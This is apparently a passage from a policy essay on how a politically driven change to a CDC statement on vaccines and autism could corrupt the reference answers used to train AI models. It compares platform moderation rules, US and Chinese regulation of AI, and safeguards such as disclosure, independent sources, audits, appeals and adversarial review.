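The effect on the model would depend on how strongly it was trained. Suppose it starts out answering "no" 97% of the time, "not settled" 2% and "yes" 1%. Under the idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues used for sycophancy, the share of "not settled" answers would rise to about 5% at a training strength (β) of 1 and about 75% at a β of 5.

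A category for contested questions would not have helped here, because a developer following the new text would have labeled this question "contested". Tobacco companies wanted the same label for the harms of cigarettes. Expiry dates on reference answers could have made things worse, since a developer who rechecked an old answer of "no" against the CDC would have replaced it.

By Goldman's ratio, the new statement should carry no weight if Kennedy would have ordered it whether or not vaccines cause autism. A verifier that reads only the agency's conclusion cannot account for how the agency reached it.

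Developers disclose too little about their reference answers for outsiders to know whether anyone has trained a model this way. But social media companies have published rules that defined falsehood by what health authorities said.

### Platform rules tied to health authorities

On 8 February 2021, after consulting the WHO and other health bodies, Facebook expanded the list of Covid-19 falsehoods it would remove to include claims that the virus was man-made and that vaccines cause autism. On 26 May it stopped removing the first claim, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin. No one had established in the meantime whether the virus was man-made.

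Politics also played a part. In internal emails that a congressional committee released in 2023, Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at the company, asked why it had removed the claim instead of labelling it. A colleague replied that the company had been under pressure from the Biden administration and others, and added, "We shouldn't have done it." In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the company's chief executive, told the committee that the government had been wrong to pressure the company over Covid-19 content, but that the company had made the decisions itself.

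From May 2020, YouTube prohibited medical claims about Covid-19 that contradicted local health authorities or the WHO. In 2021 it extended its rules to approved vaccines in general, and listed the claim that they cause autism as an example of prohibited content. Local authorities and the WHO did not always agree. The CDC recommended cloth masks for the public in April 2020, but the WHO did not do so until June.

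YouTube later folded its medical rules into a simpler policy in 2023 and dropped its last separate rules on Covid-19 in December 2024. In September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that creators banned under the abandoned rules could apply to return. If YouTube's original rule had still applied to vaccines that November, an American video could have broken it whichever side it took, by contradicting either the WHO or the CDC.

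Training a model on an authority's position carries the same two risks. The authority may change its position for any reason, and a government may pressure the company directly. In other ways the problem is worse than it was at Facebook. Facebook's rule forbade one claim but did not require anyone to assert the opposite, while a verifier whose reference answer is "no" also gives a score of zero to "nobody knows". Facebook users could see that their posts were gone and complain, but chatbot users never see the reference answers. Facebook could also end its rule in a day, while a developer would have to retrain the model to undo the effect of a reference answer.

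Comparing the choice of reference answers to the removal of posts overstates the problem in one way. A platform that removes a post silences someone else, whereas a developer that chooses a reference answer decides what its own product will tell people. Users who dislike the answer can still publish theirs. The developer's right to choose is therefore easier to defend, and a government that makes the choice for it is harder to defend.

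### US rules on truth-seeking AI

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, that sets out two principles for the language models federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". "Ideological neutrality" requires it to be a nonpartisan tool and bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

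The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued the implementing guidance in December 2025. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts for language models, and OMB gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors have to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. An agency can ask for more, such as system prompts or details of training that affects factual accuracy. A vendor that doesn't comply can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model.

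Supporters argue that a government may decide what it buys, and that the order leaves companies free to sell other models to everyone else. They can also point to a real example mentioned in the order, a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as popes and the Founding Fathers, as Google's image generator did in early 2024. The disclosure rules are fairly light, and the order instructs OMB to allow for technical limits and let vendors comply in different ways.

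Critics such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, object that the order lets the government pressure companies into adopting its own biases. Companies seldom build a separate model for each customer, so terms written for agencies may affect everyone. The order's text gives the objection some support, because its list of ideological concepts includes "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism". Whether employers reject equally qualified applicants because of their race is partly a question of fact, which researchers have tested by sending out matched job applications. An official who treats the whole subject as ideology decides how to classify that question before looking at the evidence.

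The order also does not specify whose information counts as reliable. After the CDC's change, an official could argue that a model that flatly denies a link between vaccines and autism has failed to acknowledge uncertainty. The vendor could answer, with much better evidence, that agreeing with the CDC would be untruthful. The agency buying the model would decide first, and Kennedy's health department is one of the buyers.

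### China's question banks

China regulates models offered to the general public, not just those the state buys. Its *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites people to subvert the state or undermine national unity. A draft had required generated content to be true and accurate. The final text calls for effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable, which is a more achievable requirement for developers.

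The measures cover training as well as output. Providers must work to improve the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, write clear rules for annotators, and check samples of their labels. Services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities.

In February 2024 China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, which sets detailed requirements for that assessment. It lists 31 risks, including subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, and requires each provider to keep three banks of test questions.

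| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample tested | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test questions | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last bank must include questions about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a provider can't pass by training its model to avoid every sensitive subject. Under the document, providers are also asked to bring answers closer to scientific common sense and *mainstream understanding*. This rule relies on consensus in a country where the state has great power over which views become mainstream. A national standard based on these requirements, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

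Chinese officials describe the rules as a balance between development and security. The rules give companies numerical targets instead of vague duties, and many of the 31 risks, such as fraud and discrimination, would worry any regulator. The objection is that the same state defines the forbidden subjects, approves the services and can punish people who complain about either. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated about four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as American models did. The centre is part of a rival government, so it would be useful for a neutral group to repeat the test, but the finding is what one would expect given the rules.

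American vendors can sue over the government's terms, or refuse them and keep their other customers. A Chinese provider that wants to serve the Chinese public has no comparable choice.

### *Truthful AI* and the danger of capture

Owain Evans, Owen Cotton-Barratt and colleagues foresaw much of this in *Truthful AI* (2021), before chatbots were widely used. They proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning false statements that a system should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. Institutions would assess systems before release and judge their statements afterwards. Developers would train models for truthfulness using curated data and human feedback.

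They also warned that political interests could capture these institutions and use them for censorship and propaganda. Their standard offers some protection because it concerns clear and avoidable errors. A captured institution would have to argue, for example, that a model was negligent to tell parents that vaccines do not cause autism, even though the WHO and dozens of studies supported that claim. But the institution would also judge that argument, so the protection depends on procedures that limit what the institution can do.

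### Published sources and rules

The simplest procedure is disclosure. In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018), Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that dataset builders document where their data came from, who labelled it and how. Parts of this are now common. Google publishes its guidelines for search raters, OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. None of these disclosures has to include the source of each reference answer or the rule used to classify a question as settled.

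With such a list, outsiders would have known on 19 November 2025 which models depended on the CDC. Journalists found the change within a day because they could compare the new page with the old one, and a dated record of labels would allow the same comparison. Disclosure would also help when the supporting research is called into question. In June 2026, three studies that Kennedy had favoured were facing retraction or scrutiny (Walker, 2026, *3 of RFK Jr.'s Favorite Anti-Vax Studies Are Being Retracted or Scrutinized*).

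Disclosure would not have stopped the change, though, because Kennedy made it openly. A public list of sources also shows interested parties which institutions are worth trying to control. A published rule would do more if it required the developer to cite new evidence before changing a label, because in this case there was none.

### Several independent sources

Under a stronger rule, no single institution could change a label. Dataset builders already use a modest version for simple facts. For SimpleQA, OpenAI kept a question only if a second person, who had not seen the first answer, reached the same one. After the CDC's change, doctors and educators made a similar adjustment for themselves. Brown (2026), in *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, reports that many paediatricians no longer send families to the CDC and that some have written their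 own material. The website History of Vaccines updated its article on autism with other sources, as it explains in History of Vaccines' *Why Have Vaccines Been Ruled Out as a Cause of Autism?*

Under this safeguard, a developer might have relied on the CDC, the WHO, the American Academy of Pediatrics and Denmark's public health institute, and changed a label only if three of the four changed position. The "no" label on whether vaccines cause autism would easily have stayed in place.

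How much the rule helps depends on whether the sources are politically independent of each other. If each of the four has a 10% chance of falling under political control in some period, independently of the others, the chance that at least three do is about 0.4%. But if three of them were the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration and the National Institutes of Health, which all answer to Kennedy, one appointment could change the label and the risk would return to about 10%. A developer should therefore count governments and funders instead of agencies. This slows correction when one institution notices a real mistake before the others do.

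### Outside audit

The institutions that Evans and colleagues propose would in effect be auditors. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires something similar for the largest online platforms, which must pay for an independent audit every year. For AI, outsiders have mostly audited public test sets, as FutureHouse did with *Humanity's Last Exam*, or tested finished models, as the US government did with DeepSeek's. No law discussed here gives an independent auditor the right to see the reference answers that companies use in training.

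An auditor who compared a developer's vaccine labels from October and December 2025 would have found that "no" had changed to "not settled" without any new study to justify it. If the audit had taken place before training, the developer could easily have restored the old label. By a year later, the model would already have learned the new one.

Auditors can easily lose their independence. The federal government had a committee of outside vaccine experts, and Kennedy replaced every member, as Swenson notes. A developer whose auditors came from that committee would have gotten approval for the new label. Fixed terms and appointments by several unrelated bodies would slow such a takeover.

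### Appeal

Platforms also provide the best examples of an appeals process. In 2018 civil liberties organisations and academics published the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should tell people why they removed a post and let them appeal. The Digital Services Act made appeals a legal duty in the EU. Meta, Facebook's parent company, set up an Oversight Board of outsiders, and in April 2023 the board advised it to reassess each of the roughly 80 Covid-19 claims it was still removing. The board also asked Meta to disclose government requests to remove such content. The same rule would work equally well for government requests to change reference answers.

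Rules on AI contain weaker safeguards. OMB requires that federal users have a way to report bad answers, and China's measures require providers to handle complaints from the public. But a complaint about an answer won't necessarily lead anyone to the label that caused it.

In the CDC's case, a paediatrician who challenged the new label before a competent panel would almost certainly have won. But opponents of vaccines could have used the same procedure against the old label. The CDC itself presented its change as a kind of correction, and ACSH's *Vaccines, Autism, and a CDC That Blinked* reports that the agency justified it under the Data Quality Act, a 2000 law that lets people ask federal agencies to correct their information. A right of appeal protects the truth only if the people who hear the appeal are independent of whoever wants the change and require evidence from both sides.

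### Reviewers who disagree

The remaining safeguard is to have people with opposing views review each label, as Community Notes does for corrections on X. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted a related method for science, adversarial collaboration, in which researchers on opposite sides of a dispute agree in advance on a test. Some psychologists use it, but no major AI developer has described using either method to approve its reference answers.

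The result in the CDC's case would have depended on who sat on the panel. Cassidy had voted to confirm Kennedy, yet like the American Academy of Pediatrics, he publicly called any statement that vaccines cause autism wrong and irresponsible. A panel of doctors from both parties might well have kept the "no". If half the panel had been Kennedy's allies, they would have rejected "no" and the others would have rejected "not settled". That would have left the question without a reference answer, and a preference model would have scored the responses to it.

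A developer could avoid that outcome by requiring agreement across camps to change a label but not to keep it. This rule would have protected the "no" on autism even from a hostile panel. But it would also have protected a "false" label given in March 2020 to the claim that SARS-CoV-2 came from a laboratory, for as long as one camp was willing to defend that label.
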